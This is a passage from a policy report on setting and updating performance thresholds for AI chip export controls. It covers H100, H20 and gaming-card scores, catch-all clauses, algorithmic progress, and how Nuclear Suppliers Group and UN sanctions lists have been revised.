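Counting every circuit on the silicon, whether or not it works, would be simple but would produce absurd results. The H100's silicon has 144 processing blocks, and Nvidia enables 132 of them because few chips come out of the factory without defects. Counting all 144 would raise the H100's TPP to about 17,300 and give the H20 the same score. Manufacturers can permanently disable blocks by burning out tiny fuses on the chip, which a buyer cannot repair.

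The test in Note 2 is therefore whether someone could restore the performance without replacing part of the chip. The H20 shows why officials would need an explanation from the manufacturer as well as a performance figure. It reportedly has 78 working blocks. If each ran at the H100's speed per block, the H20's TPP would be about 9,400, roughly four times its published score, so Nvidia must also have slowed each block. A licensing office would need to know whether the slowdown is in firmware or hardware.

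A chip list could control the key that removes a speed limit, as encryption controls do with "cryptographic activation tokens", which switch on a controlled function in an otherwise uncontrolled product. The United States clarified its controls on software keys in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs. Under the January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security also requires applicants to explain any change in a chip model's specifications since its launch, which would reveal a chip whose stated speed had dropped while its name stayed the same.

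### Catch-all clauses

A catch-all clause requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or its government has told it, that the buyer intends a prohibited use. The Security Council used a broader version in Resolution 2270 (2016), which extends the sanctions on North Korea to any item that a state determines could contribute to the country's nuclear or ballistic missile programmes.

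In the illustration, the clause for unlisted chips is aimed mainly at gaming cards. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s have a combined TPP of just over 250,000, about the same as sixteen H100s. An exporter could sell them to a chain of computer shops without a licence. If the buyer also ordered server cabinets and network switches, the exporter would struggle to claim not to know that the cards would be used together.

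The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence when an exporter knows that listed chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese or certain other companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a news report that relies partly on TechCrunch, equates that threshold with about 750 H100s. The rule extends the control to new destinations but not to new goods, so a data centre full of unlisted chips would not trigger it.

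Its treatment of knowledge is still worth copying. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the bureau expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. The duty continues after delivery, because a data centre that later begins serving a restricted customer on that scale needs permission.

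Catch-all clauses are legally the weakest part of a binding list. Two states can disagree in good faith about what an exporter knew, and a government that prefers not to find out can avoid sending any notices. The clauses also put a heavy burden on small exporters. However, they let a government act quickly, because it can stop exports of a newly designed chip by letter while the parties are still discussing the figures. A catch-all clause works best when it supplements a clear threshold and requires each state to tell the others when it has used the clause.

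### An embargo and a worldwide licence rule

The two gaming cards are the only chips in the table whose treatment depends on the list's purpose. Their treatment affects most of the trade at stake, because gamers buy millions of graphics cards.

An embargo on one state can use the lower threshold. American law already has a control that starts far below 1,600. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a separate entry, 3A991.p, for chips that do 8 trillion operations a second or more, whatever the bit length. It applies for anti-terrorism reasons, so in practice it matters for a few heavily sanctioned countries. Intel's laptop chip performs fourteen times as many operations a second as the entry's threshold. Whole computers are measured on an older scale based on 64-bit arithmetic. On that scale, the general control begins above 70 units and the anti-terrorism control above 0.0128, a difference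 of more than 5,000 times.

The Security Council has set the threshold at zero for North Korea. Resolution 2397 (2017) bans exports of industrial machinery under chapters 84 and 85 of the international tariff, which include computers and integrated circuits. A customs officer can apply such a ban without knowing anything about total processing performance (TPP). But the ban also harms civilians in the target country, a problem that even the American controls take into account. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security made chips under 3A991.p eligible for an exception for consumer communication devices.

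Under the American rules of April 2024, the export requirements for an RTX 4090 gaming card depended on its destination. Exporters could send the card to many of the countries covered by the controls without notifying anyone. For China they had to use the 25-day notification procedure, as Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes. Exporters could use neither route for embargoed and sanctioned countries such as Iran and Syria, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

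A worldwide rule has that flexibility only if it sorts countries into groups. At a threshold of 1,600 with no exclusion, a shop in Belgium would need a licence to post an RTX 5070 to a customer in Luxembourg. Licensing offices do not have the staff for that. When the bureau relaxed its policy on sales to China in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

The United States came closest to a worldwide licence rule with the January 2025 framework, since abandoned, which applied only to the upper tier of chips and largely exempted 18 allies. *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), an article on the site of the legal directory Legal 500, describes the rules that were in force instead. They required licences for exports to about 40 countries, and to companies based in China and other restricted countries wherever those companies operate. The November 2026 rule added five countries.

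Those additions show the limit of a low threshold that applies to only one target. The new countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which, according to the rule, present a higher than normal risk of diversion. If an RTX 5070 needs no licence for Malaysia, the embargo depends on Malaysian officials stopping its resale to the target. An embargo resolution would therefore have to require every state to control re-exports to the target at the low threshold, even if the same chips can be sold freely everywhere else.

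## How fast the numbers go stale

Every figure in a chip entry reflects the products on sale when officials chose it, and it can later prove too low or too high. Manufacturers keep improving ordinary products, so laptops and gaming cards rise past a fixed threshold and the list covers goods that nobody meant to control. Researchers also find ways to train and run AI models with less computing, so chips below the threshold become more useful for the work the list is meant to prevent. Raising the threshold would exclude the ordinary products, but it would also leave more chips that are useful for that work uncontrolled.

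### How soon products reach a threshold

The time before a product line reaches a threshold depends on its present score and its doubling time:

Years left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present score)

The most detailed doubling times come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, who collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted exponential curves to them. They used theoretical peak rates because no benchmark covers chips from the whole period. They analysed the best chip of each year and then all the chips together.

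| Property | Doubling time, all chips | Growth in five years | Doubling time, best chips | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 1.43 years | 11.3 times | 1.32 years | 13.8 times |
| Memory size | 3.29 years | 2.9 times | 2.66 years | 3.7 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 years | 2.8 times | 2.68 years | 3.6 times |

TPP roughly follows 16-bit performance, so the TPP of data-centre chips rises about elevenfold in five years, while their bandwidth rises only about threefold. A fixed TPP threshold therefore goes out of date faster than a fixed bandwidth limit.

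A limit set just above an ordinary product goes stale quickly, even if the metric grows slowly. The illustrative entry has a memory bandwidth limit of 2,000 GB/s, and the RTX 5090 gaming card already reaches 1,792. Gaming cards use GDDR memory, whose bandwidth has grown by about 13% a year in Nvidia's data-centre range. At that rate the top gaming card would pass 2,000 GB/s within a year, though in practice this would happen when the next model is released. A limit of 3,300 GB/s would last about five years and would still cover the H20, which has 4,000. But it would also let Nvidia sell a version of the H20 with 3,200 GB/s, only a fifth less than the original.

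The entry's exclusion for gaming cards has the same weakness. Its memory limit is 32 GB, exactly what the RTX 5090 has. Its limit on data exchange with other chips is 150 GB/s, but the next version of the standard connection between a card and its computer runs at 256 GB/s.

It is much less certain when ordinary products will reach a TPP threshold, because nobody knows whether they will improve as fast as data-centre chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, found that 16-bit performance grew only 36% a year, against 62% in the MIT study. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference to Epoch's wider sample of about 170 devices, including rarely used ones, and to its separate treatment of matrix circuits such as Tensor Cores. The TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card grew more slowly still, from about 5,285 in October 2022 to 6,704 in January 2025, or about 11%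 a year.

| Product and threshold | At 62% a year | At 36% a year | At 11% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop chip (920) reaches 1,600 | 1.1 years | 1.8 years | 5.3 years |
| RTX 5070 gaming card (1,976) reaches 4,800 | 1.8 years | 2.9 years | 8.5 years |
| Laptop chip (920) reaches 4,800 | 3.4 years | 5.4 years | 16 years |

The 11% rate rests on just two products, so drafters should not rely on it. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that data-centre chips will keep improving as fast as they have, since much of the recent gain came from shorter number formats and from joining several dies in one package, and both methods may soon yield less. The B300, for example, has 3.5 times the TPP of the H100 but only about 1.8 times the performance density, because it spreads its performance over two dies of nearly the maximum size. A density threshold therefore goes out of date more slowly than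 a TPP threshold when manufacturers improve chips by adding silicon.

Limits on totals go stale too. If the best chips' performance keeps doubling every 1.32 years, a single chip will exceed the 253,184 TPP that MIRI's draft treaty allows for a whole undeclared cluster in about three years. Fixed quotas also shrink as a share of the industry's total capacity, which grows faster than the performance of any one chip because manufacturers also sell more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed quota equal to 1% of the total would be about 0.015% of it three years later.

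### What the 23.6-fold gap compares

If an export ceiling stays fixed while the best chips improve, the gap between them widens. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured this gap by dividing the TPP of the best Nvidia chip available in the United States by that of the best chip Nvidia could export to restricted countries. Under the January 2025 rules, the ratio was 23.6, based on the B300 and the H20. In December 2025 the American government agreed to let approved customers buy the H200, which cut the ratio to 3.54. The ratio would be the same under the original 2022 rule, which allowed Nvidia to export the H800, a chip with the same TPP as the H200.

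If the H200 remained the ceiling, the gap would widen again. At the growth rate of the best chips, the ratio would return to 23.6 in about three and a half years. An observer who looked only at the ratio might think Washington had tightened its policy again.

Both ratios assume that the controls work and that nobody outside American jurisdiction sells a comparable chip. That assumption is doubtful for China. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip, has a TPP of about 12,800 by the company's own figures, so the B300 is about 4.4 times as fast. The change of policy therefore reduced the B300's lead over the best chip a Chinese buyer could get only from 4.4 times to 3.5 times. The change matters more for the quantity of chips available, since Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2% in 2027.

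The size of the gap also depends on which property is measured. The B300 has twice the memory bandwidth of the H20 and 1.7 times that of the H200, so for a buyer who mainly wants to generate text for a few users, the gap has always been far smaller than a factor of 23.6.

### The computer thresholds of the 1990s

Governments have already had this problem with ordinary computers. For more than a decade, the United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement measured computers by composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations a second (MTOPS). They then replaced both the threshold and the unit, adopting the weighted teraflop (WT). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) gives the main steps in the rule that introduced the WT.

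| Date | Level above which the general control applied |
|---|---|
| Until 1998 | 260 MTOPS |
| 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS |
| After 1998 | several further increases |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT |
| Current rules | 70 WT |

The threshold rose nearly eightfold in a single step in 1998. Since 2006 it has risen about 93-fold, doubling roughly every three years.

In 2004 the Departments of Defense and Energy assessed the government's needs and ran benchmark tests, and the agencies concerned concluded that the MTOPS formula itself could not keep up with changes in computer design. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then perform quickly for sound and video, so it overstated those processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also gave clusters of off-the-shelf processors scores too close to those of the specialised vector supercomputers that mattered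 more for weapons research.

People had been suggesting replacements since 1999. Some wanted only to count processors, while others wanted to add memory or interconnect bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected them all because they raised problems of definition or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers. The formula it chose counts only 64-bit operations, in trillions per second, and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others.

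Officials set the threshold at 0.75 WT partly because they could no longer control access to performance below that level. Chinese institutions had used ordinary parts to build clusters that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers, so a lower threshold would have restricted sales without denying them that performance.

The new formula suited the weapons simulations officials had in mind, but it works badly for AI. An H100 does 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so it scores 20 or 60 WT depending on the weighting, below the present threshold of 70. The B300 is far better for AI, but Nvidia gave it so little 64-bit circuitry that a server with eight of them would score 9 at most. Officials had removed short numbers from the formula because they considered them a distortion, but less than two decades later AI relied on them. A treaty should therefore provide for changing the formula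 as well as the threshold.

Changing both took a year, even among governments that broadly agreed. The United States proposed the 0.75 level in April 2005, the Wassenaar members adopted it in December, and the US rule took effect in April 2006. US law also required the president to report to Congress 60 days before changing the level for certain countries. At the rate in the MIT study, data-centre chips would have improved by 62% between the proposal and the rule taking effect.

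Officials also failed to update some of the numbers. One procedure for terrorism-related licences exempted controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS. When controls began at 260 MTOPS, some computers qualified, but after 1998 no controlled computer was slow enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security admits that it "repeatedly overlooked" the figure when it raised the main threshold. An international text can avoid this by stating each number once and referring to it everywhere else.

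Another threshold, for anti-terrorism controls, was still 6 MTOPS in 2006, perhaps on purpose. That is about the performance of an Intel 386, a processor from 1985, so the control covered practically every computer on sale. This may be acceptable for an embargo on a few countries, where the threshold in effect bans computers in general, but a worldwide licence rule could not work with a threshold so out of date.

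### Algorithms and chips below the threshold

Anyone could tell when computers had outgrown the old thresholds by comparing a new data sheet with the list. Progress in algorithms is harder to see. Researchers usually measure it by how much the training FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year, and their estimates differ greatly.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. They then used a simple relationship:

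C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training FLOP, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, in which models of different sizes share a training method. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the FLOP needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

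The result depends heavily on k. The factor is four with the Llama 2 family alone and twenty with Llama 3.1, because when extra computing appears to improve models only a little, the method attributes the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, they got a factor of nine, with a range of 3 to 40.

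Other estimates are much lower or higher. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6× a year with the amount of data and model size held fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 2.83×. The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reached each capability level with the least training so far. Its weighted average is 60× and its median is 16×, though its author expects the true figure to be about 20×, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2× and 200×.

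These estimates partly measure different things. If most of the gain comes from better training data, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* presents as possible, a study that holds the data fixed will miss it. The important quantity for a threshold is the least compute a later developer would need to match a known model by any method, and the higher estimates come closer to measuring that. They may still be too high, because developers also tune newer models to the benchmarks.

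The table applies the estimates to MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times that limit.

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Time until a 10²⁴ run matches the largest of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 4.9 years | 13 years |
| 2.83 times | 2.2 years | 6 years |
| 6 times | 15 months | 3.5 years |
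| 16 times | 10 months | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 18 months |

A treaty that takes two years to negotiate could start with a limit that is already several times too loose, or more than a thousand times too loose on the highest estimate. Even on the middle estimates, the limit would need to fall every year.

A fixed limit still slows developers down. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year, roughly the distance from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to its GPT-5. If training compute stayed constant, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year, so a developer at the limit would advance a little over half as fast as the leaders. The 0.3 estimate is also highly uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units.

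The best reason to expect the numbers to age more slowly is that some algorithms help mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates from experiments and attributes most of the algorithmic gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as the amount of computing grows. As Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains, a single improvement of this kind can look like a steady stream of new ones while training runs are growing. Developers stuck at a fixed scale would have seen much less progress. If that remains true, a list that keeps a buyer's clusters small also keeps the buyer from getting some of the benefit of published research.

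That evidence covers the initial training of models up to 2023, before reasoning models spread. It is also of little use for assessing distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a stronger one, because Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate. A buyer with weak chips could still use the technique.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, and says controls on computing would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Today an RTX 5090 running at 40% of its peak would need about 1,900 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed for the same capability fell sixfold a year, then in a little over four years the card could do the training in one year. If it fell threefold a year, reaching that point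 would take about seven years. These estimates count only arithmetic. The card's 32 GB of memory holds a model of about 2 billion parameters during ordinary training, so matching that capability on one card would also require large advances in what small models can do.

Limits on memory bandwidth also go stale in this way, because a chip generates text faster when a smaller model can do the same job. A chip with just under 2,000 GB/s of bandwidth can generate at most 33 tokens a second for one user from a model with 30 billion parameters. If a model with 10 billion parameters became equally good, the same chip could reach 100 tokens a second, as fast as AMD's MI325X runs the larger model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, although cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers account for part of the drop.

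Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a published method. He thinks governments would probably need to restrict some AI research to hold back AI for more than a few months. A list of controlled goods cannot restrict research, and such restrictions would be hard to verify. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers, but these would not help much once AI systems do the research themselves.

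### Ways of moving the threshold

Governments could review the figures on a fixed schedule, or write a formula into the list that updates them automatically. The formula could track the best chip on sale or consumer products. The table shows how a threshold that starts at 4,800 TPP would change over five years under each choice. The assumptions are that the best chip starts at the B300's 56,000 TPP and doubles in performance every 1.32 years, that gaming cards improve by 11% a year, and that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

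| Rule | Threshold after five years | Best chip compared with threshold | Useful computing from a chip at the threshold, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it at 4,800 | 4,800 | 161 times | 243 times |
| 8.6% of the best chip | 66,300 | 12 times | 3,400 times |
| 2.4 times a mid-range gaming card | 8,100 | 96 times | 410 times |
| Lower it threefold a year | 20 | 39,000 times | no change |

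Indexing the threshold to the best chip preserves almost all of the leaders' advantage. The ratio of the best chip to the threshold stays at 12, so buyers below the threshold always have chips about five years behind the best. But the H100 would leave the list in a little over two years, and within about five years a buyer could import a chip close to today's B300 without a licence. Measured by what the buyer can do with the chip, this is about fourteen times looser than leaving the threshold unchanged.

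As the frontier advances, a threshold indexed to it will eventually let everyone have any given amount of computing. That is acceptable to a government that only wants its own industry or armed forces to stay ahead. But if a certain amount of computing is enough to do serious harm, it will still be enough when the leaders have twelve times as much.

The index would also need protection from the companies it affects. The American company Cerebras makes a processor that fills a whole silicon wafer and has several times the peak rate of a B300. If the formula used the fastest chip, one such product could multiply the threshold. A median of the five best-selling data-centre chips would be steadier, but somebody would have to collect the sales figures, and the formula would still treat two dies in one package as a better chip.

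Tying the threshold to mass-market products addresses the complaint that the list covers ordinary goods. As long as gaming cards improve slowly, it also loosens the safety limit much less than tying the threshold to the best data-centre chips. If gaming cards began to improve as fast as those chips, the two formulas would give the same result. Nvidia makes both kinds of product and could raise the threshold by selling a few very fast gaming cards, so the formula should count only products that sell in large numbers, perhaps a million a year.

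The Wassenaar members did something similar with a forecast in 2005, when they set one threshold, for software and technology, at 0.04 WT because chipmakers expected to be producing chips just below that level by the end of 2007. The example in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule is a dual-core 4 GHz Itanium processor, which would have scored 0.0384 WT, but Intel never sold an Itanium faster than 2.66 GHz. With forecasts, officials don't have to revise a threshold every year, but the forecasts come from companies that gain from a high threshold.

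A scheduled review can consider things that a formula leaves out, such as a new kind of chip or evidence that a model is dangerous. Aarne and Petrie expect states to renegotiate thresholds continually. They would raise the size limit for clusters of chips without security processors if oversight worked well, and lower it if oversight failed or if the models people could train on these clusters proved more dangerous than expected. Caputo notes that EU law already requires the European Commission to keep its criteria for high-risk general-purpose models up to date.

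Even with a review every two years, data-centre chips would improve 2.6-fold between reviews. Over the same period, the computing needed for a given capability would fall ninefold at a rate of threefold a year, or 36-fold at sixfold a year. If the parties then failed to agree on a new number, the old one would stay for another two years.

The last row of the table shows why no single threshold per chip can serve as an absolute safety limit for long. The threshold would have to fall so quickly that it would cover Intel's laptop chip after 18 months, or sooner if laptops kept improving. Drafters can put this off by setting two separate limits. The threshold that defines a controlled chip could follow mass-market products, while the safety limit applied to the total computing power that anyone may hold without inspection. That total could fall each year without putting any laptop under licence,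 but not indefinitely. If MIRI's limit of sixteen H100s shrank threefold a year, it would equal one of today's laptop chips in about five years.

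## How nuclear supplier lists are updated and how UN committees have followed them

Someone has to carry out the threshold reviews that a treaty schedules. The Security Council has tried to keep technical lists current in its sanctions on North Korea and Iran. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that both embargoes apply to dual-use goods on the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a similar group for missile parts. The supplier groups revise the lists, and UN bodies decide whether to adopt each new version.

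### How the NSG changes its lists

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has 48 member governments, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Part 1 of its lists covers goods specially designed for nuclear use, such as reactor vessels and enrichment centrifuges. Part 2 covers dual-use goods that ordinary factories also buy, such as high-strength steel and precision machine tools.

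Any government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group can propose a change to the group's control lists. Specialists from the member states discuss it in the Technical Experts Group, which can only advise. The governments then adopt the change by consensus, usually around their yearly plenary meeting, so any one of them can block it. They send the new text to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has no say in the contents and publishes it as a new revision of information circular INFCIRC/254.

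Each government then has to write the change into its own rules, which can take years. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the NSG's 2013 changes into American law in August 2014, in a rule that also carried out an understanding from 2005.

New versions appear roughly every three years. Part 1 had new versions in November 2012, November 2013, November 2016 and October 2019, and Part 2 in June 2010, November 2013 and November 2016. The 2013 versions followed a three-year review of both lists and contained dozens of amendments. Most revisions are smaller and clarify definitions or add an item, leaving most thresholds unchanged.

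The thresholds can last because many of them depend on physics. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it in a thin tube, and a faster tube separates it better. The tube bursts when the stress in its wall exceeds the strength of the metal, which gives a simple limit:

Highest wall speed = √(strength ÷ density)

The NSG controls maraging steel, a very strong steel with a density of about 8,000 kilograms per cubic metre, at strengths of 1,950 megapascals (MPa) or more. A spinning tube of steel at that threshold can reach a wall speed of about 494 metres a second. The threshold for aluminium alloys is 460 MPa, which corresponds to about 405 metres a second. These speeds will be as useful for enriching uranium in thirty years as they are now, so the thresholds would need to rise only if ordinary industry began to use much stronger metals in large quantities.

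### How quickly UN bodies adopted new versions

The Council identifies an NSG list by its revision number. Resolution 2087 of January 2013, for example, applied the North Korea sanctions to Revision 11 of Part 1 and Revision 8 of Part 2. When the NSG publishes a new version, the old one still applies until the Council, or the 1718 Committee that oversees the sanctions, replaces it.

The Committee can replace the older lists with a single sentence. On 2 April 2014 it decided that Revision 12 of Part 1 and Revision 9 of Part 2 superseded the older versions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Committee Determines Items, Designates Entities Subject to Measures Imposed* (2014). It did not have to renegotiate any threshold, because the NSG had already done so.

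The Committee next adopted new NSG versions in 2017. The UN Security Council's *Lists of Items Prohibited for Export*, the Committee's web page, cites document S/2017/908 for that decision. UN document numbers run roughly in order through the year, which suggests a date in late October. The table compares the delays, including one for a decision on Iran.

| Who adopted the version | NSG version | Published | Adopted | Delay |
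|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, for North Korea | Part 1, Rev. 11 | 12 November 2012 | 22 January 2013 | 10 weeks |
| 1718 Committee | Part 1, Rev. 12; Part 2, Rev. 9 | November 2013 | 2 April 2014 | under 5 months |
| Council, for Iran | Part 1, Rev. 13; Part 2, Rev. 10 | 8 November 2016 | 1 August 2017 | under 9 months |
| 1718 Committee | Part 1, Rev. 13; Part 2, Rev. 10 | 8 November 2016 | about October 2017 | about a year |
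| 1718 Committee | Part 1, Rev. 14 | October 2019 | not by November 2025 | over 6 years |

The Committee's early delays were short by the standards of national governments. In 2014 it adopted the NSG's changes four months before the United States put them into its own rules. But in November 2025 the Committee's page still showed the 2016 versions as the latest, and no new list of any kind after 2 October 2017.

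The Committee's missile list is even older. The Committee reissues the text of the MTCR's list as a UN document rather than citing it by revision number. It last did so in April 2014, with S/2014/253, and the MTCR has revised its list several times since.

An update after November 2025 is possible but unlikely. Russia vetoed the renewal of the Committee's Panel of Experts in March 2024, so the Committee no longer has its own specialists in nuclear goods, missiles and export controls to prepare an update.

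### How the Council pushed the Committee to act

The 1718 Committee has the same fifteen members as the Security Council but decides by consensus, so any member can block a new list. In 2016 and 2017 the Council tried to overcome this by setting deadlines. In *Resolution 2321 (2016)*, it told the Committee to adopt a list of dual-use goods related to conventional arms within 15 days and report back. If the Committee had not acted, the Council would complete the list itself within seven days of receiving that report. The Council used the same procedure in *Resolution 2375 (2017)* for two more lists, one for conventional arms and one for weapons of mass destruction.

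The threat works because the Council, unlike the Committee, does not need consensus. An elected member that blocks a list in the Committee may lose the vote in the Council, but a permanent member can block the list in either place. The only pressure the procedure puts on the five permanent members, whose agreement is usually hardest to get, is the embarrassment of a public veto.

The Committee produced six lists of goods under four resolutions in this period:

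| Resolution | Adopted | Subject of the list | Date of the Committee's list | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2270 | 2 March 2016 | weapons of mass destruction | 29 March 2016 | 27 |
| 2321 | 30 November 2016 | conventional arms | 15 December 2016 | 15 |
| 2371 | 5 August 2017 | additional goods | 18 August 2017 | 13 |
| 2371 | 5 August 2017 | conventional arms | 5 September 2017 | 31 |
| 2375 | 11 September 2017 | weapons of mass destruction | 29 September 2017 | 18 |
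| 2375 | 11 September 2017 | conventional arms | 2 October 2017 | 21 |

This is very fast for an international negotiation. The Wassenaar members took about eight months to agree on the American proposal for a new computer threshold in 2005. However, the deadlines were not strict. The three lists under resolutions 2270 and 2375 were each due within 15 days, and all were late. The Committee finished the first on day 27, although the Council's extra seven days would have ended on day 22 if they had started on day 15.

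The seven days probably had not started, because they begin when the Council receives the Committee's report, and a Committee that cannot agree on a list may not agree on a report either. The resolutions don't specify which list applies if both bodies fail to act, so a veto of the Council's draft would leave no list.

Resolution 1718, which imposed the original sanctions in 2006, named existing nuclear and missile lists and applied them unless the Committee amended them within 14 days. Members who disliked those lists therefore had to persuade the others to change them. The later approach, which the Council had already used in April 2009, gave members who disliked a list a reason to delay.

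Someone also has to draft the list. With its *Letter dated 11 September 2017 from the Permanent Representative* (2017), the United States sent the Council a proposal for more dual-use goods related to conventional arms on the day the Council adopted Resolution 2375. The Committee approved its list of such goods three weeks later. It probably worked this quickly because it was editing a text that one government had prepared.

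### The yearly updates that did not happen

Both resolutions also required the Committee to update the new lists every twelve months. The lists of August and September 2017 might count as an update to the December 2016 list. The two lists under Resolution 2375 were first due for an update in September 2018, but by November 2025 eight yearly due dates had passed without one.

The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 December 2018 from the Chair* (2018), which contains the Committee's annual report, records seven rounds of informal consultations in 2018. The Committee also designated 30 ships for sanctions, approved 15 humanitarian exemptions and sent 358 communications to states and other bodies. The report mentions revised guidance notes and a revised fact sheet, but no revised list of goods.

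One explanation is that the seven-day threat covered only the creation of each list, so nothing happened if the Committee missed a yearly update. But Resolution 2094 of March 2013 contained a stronger clause, which also failed. It ordered yearly reviews of the NSG and missile lists and said that the Council would complete any missed update within another thirty days. Security Council Report's *S/2014/253* identifies that resolution as the reason for the 2014 updates, which the Committee made 26 days after the first yearly deadline. In 2015 and 2016 the NSG had published nothing new to adopt. After October 2019 there were NSG changes to adopt, but neither the Committee nor the Council acted.

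The United States and North Korea began holding summit meetings in 2018, and Russia and China later argued for easing the sanctions. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution that would have tightened the sanctions. A clause that sends the question back to the Council cannot help when permanent members disagree about whether to keep the sanctions as they are.

The updates had also become less urgent because Resolution 2397's general ban on machinery, electrical equipment, vehicles and metals already covered most goods that a newer NSG list might add. The detailed lists still mattered for chemicals, software and technical knowledge. The record therefore doesn't show whether the Committee would have neglected a list if no broader ban had covered the same goods.

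Updating a list has little effect if states don't apply it. Resolution 2375 required every state to report within 90 days on how it had carried out the resolution. By the end of 2018, more than a year after adoption, the Committee had received 83 reports, while the UN had 193 member states. Some states may have complied without reporting, but governments that did not submit this one report would have to do more under a list that changed every year.

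### The entry for neural network chips

The last list, from October 2017, already bans a kind of AI chip. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 2 October 2017 from the Chair* (2017) reproduces the list, which includes "neural network integrated circuits" under electronics but does not define them or give a performance figure.

The wording comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement's list, which has had the same entry for many years. The Committee removed Wassenaar's numbering but missed some of it. A note on integrated circuits still refers to "3.A.1.a", their number in the Wassenaar list, and the items on rockets and aircraft jump from 10 to 12. In another entry, several lines appear twice.

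The entry is older than today's AI industry. In the late 1980s and 1990s, companies made experimental chips whose circuits imitated connected nerve cells, and the phrase described them well. It is much less clear whether the phrase covers an H100, a general processor for matrix multiplication that people mostly use for neural networks. Under a broad reading, the entry would also cover the many phones and laptops that contain a small AI processor.

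American practice suggests a narrow reading. The United States has the same words in entry 3A001.a.9 of its own control list, yet the Bureau of Industry and Security added entry 3A090 for advanced AI chips in 2022. The bureau would have had much less reason to do so if 3A001.a.9 already covered Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

The vagueness does little harm in an embargo on one small economy, because an exporter in doubt can refuse the order and the ban on electrical equipment covers the chip anyway. But under a worldwide licensing rule, each state could choose the interpretation that suited its manufacturers.

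Other chip entries in the same list have exact figures. Programmable chips are banned if they can send data at 500 gigabits a second or more in one direction, or if they have more than 700 digital connections. Custom chips of unknown function are banned if they have more than 1,500 terminals, run above 3 GHz or have circuits that switch in less than 0.02 nanoseconds. The Council can evidently adopt technical thresholds for electronics, even for chips whose maker does not explain what they do.

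It has also adopted a formula. The list covers machines that print circuits on silicon if their light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or if the smallest feature they can print is 45 nanometres or less. The size of that feature is:

Smallest feature = wavelength × 0.35 ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best machines that use 193-nanometre light, made by the Dutch company ASML, have an aperture of 1.35, so the formula gives 50 nanometres. Neither test covers them, although ASML advertises a resolution of 38 nanometres. The formula was already out of date when the Committee copied it, because better optics and printing methods had made the constant of 0.35 too high. Manufacturers were soon using such machines, with several exposures for each layer, to make 7-nanometre chips.

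The list has no category for computers, which Wassenaar treats separately from electronics. This omission did not necessarily leave exporters free to sell computers to North Korea, because the Committee's other lists also applied. Two months later, the general ban in Resolution 2397 made the omission largely irrelevant.

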